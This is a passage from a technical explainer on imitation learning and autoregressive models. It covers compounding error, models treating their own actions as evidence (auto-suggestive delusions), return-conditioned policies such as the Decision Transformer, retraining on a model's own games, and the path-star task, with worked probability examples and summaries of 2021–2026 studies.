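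Combining this with a standard result on learning from samples gives a loss of at most 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 1 and δ = 5%, the loss is at most 0.085, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000. This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result because longer episodes have more opportunities for error but also provide more demonstrated steps to learn from.

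The result depends on several conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among the candidates.
- The maximum total reward must not grow with length. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound on the loss grows linearly.
- The model must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With a separate policy to learn for each step, ln |Π| grows with T, which adds another factor of T.
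- The expert must be deterministic. If the expert acts at random, the loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and when rewards accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow quadratically with length.

Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. The gap between model and expert did not grow with episode length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow in a language task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex policy. They proved that, under their conditions, no method that queries the expert can do better for every set of candidate policies. DAgger still helps a great deal in some problems, such as when the expert's first action is very hard to copy but the correction for a bad first action is easy to learn.

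The first condition often fails in practice, because a small network may be unable to represent its source, or the expert may have used information the model does not receive. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed that next-token training can then select a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the source is of order d · T, even if some available model has a distance of only d. They proved that the same growth can occur with any objective that adds up a loss for each token. Another statistical method avoids it but is impractical to compute.

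### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The Hellinger bound is also of little use when actions are continuous. A learned steering angle will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so the model and the expert disagree in nearly every episode, however small the difference. The outcome then depends on whether small differences shrink or grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. An error that grows by 10% per step, for example, is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. The expert in their construction is smooth and deterministic, and so is the learner, apart from any noise that does not depend on the state. The demonstrations are compatible with two different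 systems, each with its own expert. A policy that imitates the demonstrations well destabilises at least one of the systems, while a policy that does nothing is safe in both but imitates poorly.

The limit applies to any algorithm that learns such a policy only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning. More complex policies can avoid it. In simulations of the hard system, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by refining random noise, drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning. Choosing four or eight actions at a time, without checking the state between them, reduced the drift further. Even plain behaviour cloning can work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. The limit is also a worst-case result, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment had continuous actions too, but its errors did not grow in this way.

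### Measurements on language models

Sinha and colleagues tested how long language models can carry out a plan they already have. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

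To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

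Reasoning also let models do longer tasks in one turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If it couldn't recover from mistakes, that would require an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

LeCun's formula can be too optimistic as well. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks collapses faster than independent errors would imply, typically at lengths of 10 to 300. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that in longer answers, models were more accurate near the beginning, and answers without errors so far usually stayed correct. This correlation could arise merely because some questions are harder than others. Sinha and colleagues' edited histories are better evidence that errors cause further errors.

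Whether a model recovers depends partly on whether it can still find the correct information. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number records as it processed them, without reasoning first. In 20 runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, the model was correct again within two steps in every run. In the two-state chain, the recovery rate was zero without the reminder and close to one with it.

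Other models can find some errors themselves. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right final answer after an experimenter has inserted an error into their reasoning. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of those of a different type. Agents that recovered completely finished the task more often, but those that recovered only partly did about as badly as those that did not recover at all. An outside checker can also help. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that verifies proofs and can reject a wrong step so that the model tries again.

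### Training on the model's own continuations

DAgger needs an expert to label every state the model reaches, which would be expensive for text. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) proposes energy-based fine-tuning, which uses rollouts but needs only recorded text. The model reads the beginning of a document and writes several continuations of eight tokens each. A frozen copy of the original model converts each continuation, together with the text before it, into a list of numbers called features, and does the same for the real continuation. The training loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and the features of the real one.

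REINFORCE reduces this loss by giving each continuation a reward. With φ for the features, y for the real continuation and ŷⱼ for the j-th of n generated ones, the basic reward is

rⱼ = 2φ(ŷⱼ) · φ(y) − (2/(n − 1)) · Σ over k ≠ j of φ(ŷⱼ) · φ(ŷₖ)

The first term favours continuations that resemble the real one. The second penalises continuations that resemble each other, so the model does not write the same thing every time.

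Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on log loss and with reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing tests. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on programming questions, the best results were:

| Training | Problems solved | Cross-entropy on held-out data | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
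| Log loss | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

These scores are for models that always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, reinforcement learning that started from a fine-tuned model scored 52.9% per attempt, compared with 51.0% for energy-based fine-tuning. Energy-based fine-tuning achieved a lower cross-entropy than training directly on log loss, though the two were almost equal on raw code without questions.

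The evidence that the method reduces compounding error is indirect. Its advantage in feature-matching loss kept growing as texts got longer, well past the eight tokens used in training, but this loss would rise with length even for a perfect model, because longer texts vary more. Each training rollout also starts from recorded text and stops after eight tokens, so the model isn't trained to recover from errors made hundreds of tokens earlier. Jelassi and colleagues have not yet tested the method with long rollouts or on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

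## When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A model that predicts its training data perfectly can still fail when it acts, if the people in the data knew something that the data do not show. This differs from compounding error, which starts with a wrong prediction. In the example of the missing siren, a model that brakes and then treats its own braking as the driver's will predict an ambulance that probably isn't there. Ortega and colleagues call it an auto-suggestive delusion when a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

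### The prize-or-frog problem

Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. The record of each game shows which box he opened and that he found the prize, but not what he knew beforehand, so the location of the prize is a latent variable. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o its contents.

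A model that has learned these records perfectly gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ over θ′ of P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not. His choice therefore settles where the prize is, and

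P(o = prize | a) = Σ over θ of P(o = prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

Now suppose the model plays. It draws a box at random from its 50/50 forecast and opens it. Its history looks just like the history after the expert's choice, so it again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it drew. In fact it will find the prize half the time. The correct calculation uses do(a). Since the model chose without knowing θ, the probability of its choice is the same for every θ and cancels from Bayes' rule:

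P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(o = prize | do(a)) = Σ over θ of P(o = prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

The same factor drops out when the model updates on what it found in the box:

- treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The model can therefore learn from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

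If the model finds a frog, it is in a situation that never occurs in the records and that it gave zero probability, so the data do not determine what it will predict next. In this way, a delusion can lead a model into the unfamiliar situations where errors compound.

### Twenty rounds with five arms

The mistake can build up over repeated choices. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. Ortega and colleagues used five arms, where the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm chooses it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model is given these probabilities but not told which arm is best. In each round, it uses the history to calculate how likely the expert is to choose each arm next, then samples its own choice from those probabilities.

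If the model conditions on its past choices, it counts each one as if the expert had made it. The expert is six times as likely to choose an arm if it is the best one. If the model treats its choices as interventions, only the payouts count. The best arm is three times as likely as another arm to pay out, and a third as likely to pay nothing. Each pull therefore multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best, compared with any one of the others, as follows:

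| Result of the pull | Conditioning on the choice | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | × 18 | × 3 |
| No payout | × 2 | × 1/3 |

A model that conditions on its own actions as evidence becomes more confident that an arm is the best every time it pulls it, even when the arm gives no reward. After five failures in a row on one arm, the probability it assigns to that arm being the best rises from 20% to 89%. If the model treats its actions as interventions instead, the probability falls to 0.1%.

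Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of twenty rounds for each method. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong arm, one without ever trying the best arm, and the third settled on the best arm. All three intervening runs tried at least four arms and chose the best arm in eight or nine of the last ten rounds.

Three runs of each are too few to show how often conditioning goes wrong. They are also more repetitive than expected from the stated probabilities. A model that samples from its forecast should choose any given arm at most 60% of the time, so the eighteen consecutive choices of one arm in the first run would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The table is better evidence because it follows directly from the definition of the problem.

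The intervening policy is a form of Thompson sampling, an established method for bandit problems. It is equivalent to drawing a guess about the best arm from the current probabilities and then acting as the expert would if the guess were true. Under broad conditions, it converges to the expert's behaviour.

### A guess that becomes a fact

In a dialogue, a language model's actions are the words it writes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is then part of the text the model uses to predict its next words. In the training text, people who named a paper's author had usually looked at the paper, so the name was good evidence of who wrote it.

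Suppose a model guesses that Maxwell is the author from ten equally likely candidates, and that people who name an author are right 95% of the time. The model's guess has a 10% chance of being right. But if the model then reads the guess as ordinary text, it will continue as if the chance were 95%, and may go on to describe Maxwell's other work. A model must make this inference to achieve low log loss on text written by someone who knew who the author was.

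Ortega and colleagues make the same argument with a four-word example. If a user writes the first and third words and the model writes the second, the model should not treat its own word as evidence about anything it could not see, such as the facts or intentions behind human writing. It should treat the user's third word as evidence, because the user may know these things. In their imagined conversation with a fast-food chatbot, the chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the customer corrects it, and the chatbot soon makes the same claim again.

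### Teaching with an expert who can be queried

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids the delusion. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws a task, such as a location for the prize, and shows it to an expert but not to the model. Log loss then scores two kinds of forecast:

- In factual teaching, the model forecasts the next observation, and the target is what the environment returns.
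- In counterfactual teaching, the model forecasts the expert's next action and draws its own action from that forecast. The environment responds to the model's action. The target is the action that the expert would have taken, which the expert reveals but does not carry out.

The expert's answer is used to compute the loss but is not added to the history, which contains only the actions the model chose without knowing the task. In the box game, the model finds a frog in half of the episodes in which it opens box 1, so its forecast of a prize settles at 50%. In the bandit, the expert would choose arm 3 next in 14% of the episodes in which the model's first pull was arm 3 and gave no reward, so the model learns to give arm 3 a probability of 14%. Training on records of the expert's own play would give 27%, because the expert's earlier choice of an arm suggests that the arm is good.

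Under this training, the best possible forecasts provably treat past actions as interventions and past observations as evidence. Once trained, the model no longer needs the expert. In a dialogue, however, either party may write a given word, so the model has to learn what each word implies in both cases. A sequence of three symbols with two possible values each has 8 possible histories, but 64 if each symbol may be either an observation or an intervention.

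DAgger also queries an expert in situations the model has reached, but it does so to correct prediction errors there. Its advantage shrinks as the model learns to predict the expert exactly, whereas the bias from a latent variable remains no matter how accurate the model is.

Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert in general. Suppose the trainer replays a game in which the expert opened box 1, but the model chooses box 2. The record doesn't show what was in box 2. The trainer could switch to a record that starts with box 2, but that game had the prize in box 2, so the model would find a prize every time. Collecting more records does not help, because the expert knew where the prize was in all of them.

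The records would look the same if someone instead put the prize into whichever box the expert had just chosen. In that game, opening either box would guarantee a prize, and the confident forecast would be correct. Only an assumption about what causes what can distinguish the two games. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded building such assumptions into training on demonstrations as an open problem.

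### Learning from the model's own attempts

A model can correct its forecasts of outcomes without an expert if it can act and train on the results. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that opened when 15 switches matched a secret code, whose last five digits changed from game to game. The experts in the training records knew the whole code, so they never had to try a second combination. A small transformer trained on these records was overconfident that its own guesses would open the lock.

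They then trained it on its own attempts, labeling those that had not found the code as failures. The divergence between its forecast and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the improvement was mainly in the forecast. The expert records were still useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

This seems to conflict with a warning from Ortega and colleagues, who argue that a language model trained on its own text will only confirm its delusions. But the padlock experiment added facts the model had not produced. If a model writes that Maxwell is the author, continues as if that were true and then trains on the result, nothing in the text contradicts the guess.

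### When the problem disappears

As with the siren, conditioning and intervening give the same forecast if the model can see everything relevant that the expert saw. They also do if the expert was guessing too, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels.

Between these extremes, the size of the error depends on how informative the observations are. Suppose a label showing which box holds the prize is right 90% of the time. A model that acts on its forecasts will predict that it finds the prize in every game, but will find it in 82% of them. If the label is right 99% of the time, the model will find the prize in 98%. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains.

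A larger model or more demonstrations of the same kind can reduce compounding error by reducing prediction errors. But neither stops a model from taking its own actions as evidence, because its predictions of the expert were already correct. Better sensors can, as a microphone would in the driving log.

### Tests on language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show that language models persist in their earlier mistakes. To isolate a delusion as the cause, an experimenter would have to vary whether the writers of the training text knew something the model cannot see. None of these studies does that, and some point to other causes.

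The closest test is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then answered again with its first answer either visible or hidden. The first answer came from the same model and the same question, so seeing it should not have affected the model's confidence. When the second prompt added no other information, the model's confidence was almost exactly right with the first answer hidden and about 0.21 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, with it visible.

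We would expect this if the model took its own choice as evidence. Copying alone does not explain it, because in an easier task, when the experimenters replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, the model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. But Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for consistency with earlier commitments, similar to a known human bias. Such a drive could exist without any latent variable in the training data.

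In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers from models that could recognise the errors when asked about the facts separately. Right after giving these answers, the models took back at most about a quarter of them. A probe that reads a model's internal state for signs that it represents a statement as true was better at predicting which answers the model would take back than which were correct. When Yang and Jia shifted the internal state towards "false", the models took back more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. So the models seem to represent their own wrong answers as true. But the probe read only the state after the answer, so the models may already have represented the answer as true before writing it.

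Some errors begin with a guess about missing information, as in the Maxwell example. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used maths problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. In some cases, a model invented a detail, relied on it in later turns and reached a wrong answer. Removing the model's earlier replies restored part of the lost accuracy, but it also removed faulty reasoning and misunderstandings of the task, so the invented details may not account for all of the improvement.

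Huang and colleagues found that, in real conversations, 27 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 repeated a false fact from an earlier reply. When they replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length, none did. This shows that the length of the conversation did not cause the errors, but the replacement also removed the false fact, so the model could not have copied it.

A model that handled evidence correctly would give some weight to a user's suggestion, since the user may know something, but none to its own earlier guess. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers to spatial reasoning problems, either as the model's earlier replies or as the user's suggestion. The accuracy of three leading models fell by an average of 37% in the first case and 39% in the second. The models may have mistaken their own words for evidence, or they may have copied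 whatever answer appeared in the conversation.

Nam and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small models on conversations with inserted errors. After such errors, these models answered 43% more accurately than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method resembles counterfactual teaching, because the history contains an answer that the model should not trust and the reward depends on the correct one. It did not reliably help the models correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

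*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes a failure with a different cause. It placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Some errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, where no hidden fact could matter. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples in which writers almost never correct themselves. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its gap by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average gap by 89%.

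The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues also gave the models every fact they needed, yet the models made more errors when the history contained errors. A latent variable could still contribute to this effect if it concerned the writer instead of the task. Text with many mistakes usually comes from a careless writer, so a model that treats its own mistakes as evidence about the writer should predict more of them. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to predict likely text makes errors more likely after earlier errors.

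Reasoning models showed no such effect in that experiment, and little or no gap in Tsui's. Reinforcement learning on their own outputs may have weakened the delusion, as training on its own attempts did in the padlock model. But their training text also contains many corrections, which is how Tsui explains the result. Some reasoning models still give too much weight to their own answers. Like Gemma, o1-preview was less likely to change its answer when its first choice was visible.

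## Choosing actions by conditioning on a wanted outcome

A model that predicts recorded players reproduces their bad moves along with their good ones. If the records show how each episode ended, a user can instead ask for the actions of a player who went on to do well. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built an agent on this idea with a transformer and ordinary supervised training.

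Their model reads an episode as a repeating series of return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come), state and action. It learns to predict each action from the items before it. In the earlier two-lane example, a driver in the right lane collects rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the returns-to-go are 3, 3, 2 and 1. In the left lane, the returns-to-go are 1, 0, 0 and 0. When the model drives, the true return is still unknown, so the user enters a target. With a target of 3, the model predicts the right lane, because drivers who went on to collect 3 points took it. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target, and the model predicts the next action.

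The records do not have to come from skilled players. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a graph, where each step before the destination subtracted a point from the return. When they conditioned the model on the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths. On nine datasets of simulated robot movement, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for behaviour cloning and 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a leading offline method at the time that estimates the value of each action.

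Much of this gain may come from ignoring poor episodes. Chen and colleagues found that cloning only the best episodes could match other offline methods when data were plentiful. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) found that this filtering did at least as well as the Decision Transformer in tasks with sparse rewards.

### What the conditional probability computes

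Let R be 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | s, R = 1) = p(a | s) · p(R = 1 | s, a) / p(R = 1 | s)

The first factor is how often the recorded players chose action a in state s, and the second is how often they succeeded after choosing it. The denominator is the same for every action. The formula gives the probability that a recorded player who later succeeded had chosen a. The action with the highest probability may not be the one that gives the model the best chance of success, because a popular mediocre action can outweigh a rare good one, as in the earlier example of the experts who usually chose the worse action.

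The second factor also depends on what the recorded players did afterwards, so it will give the wrong chance of success for a model that plays better than they did.

### The three-cards game

Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win a reward of 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and every other sequence loses. The best opening is a diamond, provided the player follows it with two more.

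Suppose the records come from players who choose at random. After opening with a diamond, they win 1/4 of the time, because they must happen to choose two more diamonds. After opening with a heart, they win 1/2 of the time. A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond with probability

(1/2 · 1/4) / (1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 1/3

Once it has opened with a diamond, however, the same model always wins. All recorded players who had one diamond and went on to win chose a diamond next, so the model does too. Its opening is based on a 1/4 chance of winning, which is the random players' chance and not its own.

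The model chooses its present action as if a less competent player would choose the later ones, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) describes the mismatch: conditioning finds the actions that lead to success if later choices follow the recorded behaviour, but an agent needs the actions that lead to success if it makes those choices itself. If the model weighted the openings by its own chances of winning, which are 1 after a diamond and 1/2 after the other opening, it would choose the diamond with probability 2/3. That policy would be coherent but still not optimal, since the best policy always opens with a diamond.

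The problem resembles the auto-suggestive delusion, but here the hidden fact is who is playing. Suppose 10% of the recorded players are experts who always choose three diamonds, and the rest choose at random. Overall, 55% of players open with a diamond, but only 49% of winners do. Conditioning on a win therefore makes the best opening less likely, even though the records contain perfect play.

As with the delusion, more records of the same kind would not help, but the existing records contain enough information to find the best opening. Dynamic programming works backward from the last step, as in the definition of AIXI. It would find that the best third card after two diamonds is certain to win, then that the second diamond is also certain to win, and then that the first is.

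The example also depends on chance. If opening with a heart always scored half a point, a user could ask for a return of 1, and the model would choose three diamonds every time. In the example, the model chooses a heart only because that opening sometimes produces the same outcome as the best play.

### Retraining on the model's own games

The cure that Douglas and colleagues propose is to let the model play, train it on the results and condition on winning again. After the first round of conditioning, the model wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of those it opens with a heart. Diamonds therefore open 1/3 of its games and hearts win another 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, so half of its wins start with a diamond. From then on, the odds of a diamond double each time:

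| Times conditioned on winning | Probability of opening with a diamond | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round makes the opening worse but still raises the expected reward, because the second and third cards improve so much. The opening can improve only after that.

Douglas and colleagues proved that the process converges to an optimal policy under these assumptions:

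- The environment is a Markov decision process with a fixed starting state, a fixed number of steps, and finitely many states and actions.
- The only reward is a success or failure at the end.
- The original policy gives every action a positive probability in every state.
- Each round of training learns the conditional probabilities exactly.

For a game with a single choice, k rounds of conditioning give

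πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) · p(R = 1 | a)ᵏ

The odds of any worse action against the best one shrink by a constant factor each round, so they approach zero. In a longer game, the choice at the last step becomes optimal first, because nothing comes after it. The success rates of the actions one step earlier then approach their values under optimal play, so the choice at that step becomes optimal too, and so on back to the first move. The incoherence disappears in the limit. Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how much another round of conditioning would change the policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over all states.

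The last two assumptions are hard to meet in practice. If the best action starts with a probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 games will probably not contain it.

Douglas and colleagues tested the method on noughts and crosses. They trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then fine-tuned it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games in which it moved first. With 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. A perfect player would beat a random opponent almost every time.

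These results agree with the theory but do not show that less incoherence caused the gains. More training on positions from the model's own games could also have helped. In games where the model moved first, the measured divergence between the model with and without conditioning fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a decline only in the limit.

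### Lucky gambles

Conditioning on a high return can fail even in a game with a single choice, where there are no later moves to misjudge. Suppose one option always pays 0.99, and the other pays 1 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Recorded players choose each half the time. If a user asks for a return of 1, the model always gambles, because every player who received 1 had gambled. It earns 0.01 on average. This lottery comes from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*

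Training on the model's own games does not help here. Gambling is the only way to get exactly 1, so conditioning on that return again leaves the policy unchanged. Retraining makes the requested outcome more likely, but that outcome was a poor target. A user who asked for 0.99 would get the safe option every time.

In other cases, no target produces the best policy. Suppose option A wins 90% of the time and option B wins 10% of the time, but recorded players choose A only 10% of the time. Winners are then equally likely to have chosen either option, so a model conditioned on winning wins 50% of the time, while the best policy wins 90%. The only other possible target is losing. Retraining helps in this case because winning is the right target, and the model's share of A choices rises from 50% to 90% and then to 99%.

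According to *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), a model trained in this way can achieve a goal reliably only if learning that the goal was achieved would not change the forecast of how the environment responds to the actions. In the lottery, learning that a gambler received 1 changes the probability of a winning ticket from 1% to 100%. Every gamble in the successful episodes wins, so the model copies behaviour that would make sense if gambles always won.

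One remedy, called ESPER, replaces each episode's actual return with an average. A neural network groups episodes so that an episode's group reveals the player's behaviour but does not help predict the environment's chance events. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the lottery, the groups would be the safe choices, with an average of 0.99, and the gambles, with an average of 0.01. Asking for the highest label then selects the safe option.

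Paster and colleagues compared the methods on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which random tiles appear after each move. Out of a possible 1, the highest average reward was 0.57 for the Decision Transformer, 0.70 for Conservative Q-Learning and 0.81 for ESPER. Training on all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve return conditioning, but it did improve ESPER. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

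### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the method works under three conditions:

- The target return occurs in the records with probability at least α from every starting state.
- The environment is nearly deterministic, so that each step departs from its usual result with probability at most ε.
- The program lowers the target by each reward received, as the Decision Transformer's does.

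If an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, then

target return − expected return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In a deterministic environment, ε is zero and the model achieves its target on average. A user who knows the best possible return can therefore get an optimal policy, as long as that return appears in the records. The random walks through the graph meet these conditions. In the lottery, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.005, so the bound is 2.02, which is useless because the largest possible return is 1. Even a small amount of chance makes the method unreliable when the target return is as rare as the accidents that produce it.

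These guarantees assume unlimited data. Even in a deterministic environment, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with their length, because return conditioning needs data containing whole episodes with the target return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a problem with episodes of H steps that takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or about ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming needs only examples of the individual steps. It can combine the good beginning of one episode with the good ending of another, which return conditioning cannot do in general.

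Repeating the process does not always remove the need for a nearly deterministic environment. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn to reach many different goals, using each episode as an example of how to reach whatever goal it reached. It proves that repeated training finds optimal policies in deterministic environments and, under certain conditions, nearly optimal policies in environments that are close to deterministic. In some environments with more chance, a tiny change in the probabilities can change performance abruptly. The theorem by Douglas and colleagues allows chance events because every new game aims at the same goal, so the data do not include games that reached that goal by accident while aiming at another.

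### Repeated retraining as reinforcement learning

Karwowski and Douglas proved that no round of retraining lowers the probability of success. They also showed that, if actions have deterministic effects on the state, k rounds are equivalent to conditioning the original model once, with each sequence's probability of success raised to the power k. In the three-cards game, this means conditioning the random players' choices on the same three cards winning k times in a row. Three diamonds always win, and a sequence starting with a heart wins k times in a row with probability (1/2)ᵏ. The odds of opening with a diamond are therefore 1/4 to (1/2)ᵏ, which gives the table's probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5.

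This connects retraining to a standard form of reinforcement learning. With p for the original model, the policy after k rounds is also the one that maximises

the average log-probability of success − (1/k) · KL(π ‖ p)

The second term penalizes departures from the original model, and each round weakens this penalty. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes such a penalty. The equivalence also means that a developer can get the improvement either by retraining the model once or by sampling many answers at each use and keeping the best.

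When actions have uncertain effects, retraining and the stricter criterion can favour different actions. Suppose one action leads to certain success or certain failure with equal probability, while another always leads to a state with a 60% chance of success. Two rounds of retraining weight these actions by 0.5² and 0.6², so the first gets a probability of 41%. Conditioning the original model on two successes from the state the action led to weights them by 0.5 and 0.36, so the first action gets 58%. The stricter criterion brings back the luck problem, while retraining still favours the action that succeeds more often.

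Karwowski and Douglas also relate incoherence to a finding by Laidlaw and colleagues that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the actions that look best under random later play are also best under optimal play. In the three-cards game, the action that looks best under random later play is not the best under optimal play. Karwowski and Douglas suggest that reinforcement learning may therefore perform poorly for the same reason as conditioning, but they have not worked out the connection in detail, and their experiments used only toy environments.

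Some newer methods condition on an action's advantage, which is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state. Using the expected return averages out luck. In the lottery, the advantage is 0.49 for the safe option and −0.49 for the gamble. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) proves that giving more weight to actions with a higher advantage improves on the original policy. After training, the user can still adjust how much more weight those actions get. But in the three-cards game, opening with a diamond has an advantage of −1/8 when estimated from random play, so the model still needs to learn from its own play.

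The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined the two remedies in *π∗0.6* (2025). Its robots attempted tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, sometimes with human corrections, and the company used the results to update the advantage estimates and fine-tune the model. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The human corrections make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the robots' own attempts.

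## Why training on correct prefixes can fail to teach lookahead

Even a model that predicts its records perfectly can have delusions and make incoherent choices. Teacher forcing can also fail in a more basic way, by leaving a model unable to predict one crucial step, even in new examples of the same kind it trained on. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a small puzzle called the path-star task.

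### The path-star task

Several arms lead out from a start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The model has to write the path from the start to the goal. In this example, the start is 10, the goal is 29, and there are five arms:

- 10 → 42 → 7 → 63 → 18
- 10 → 25 → 91 → 3 → 56
- 10 → 88 → 14 → 70 → 29
- 10 → 31 → 66 → 9 → 77
- 10 → 5 → 48 → 82 → 36

The model receives the 20 connections, such as 14 → 70 and 10 → 5, in random order rather than arm by arm, followed by the start and the goal. The node numbers change from one example to the next. The easiest solution is to work backward from the goal. Only 70 leads to 29, only 14 leads to 70, and only 88 leads to 14, so the path must begin with 88.

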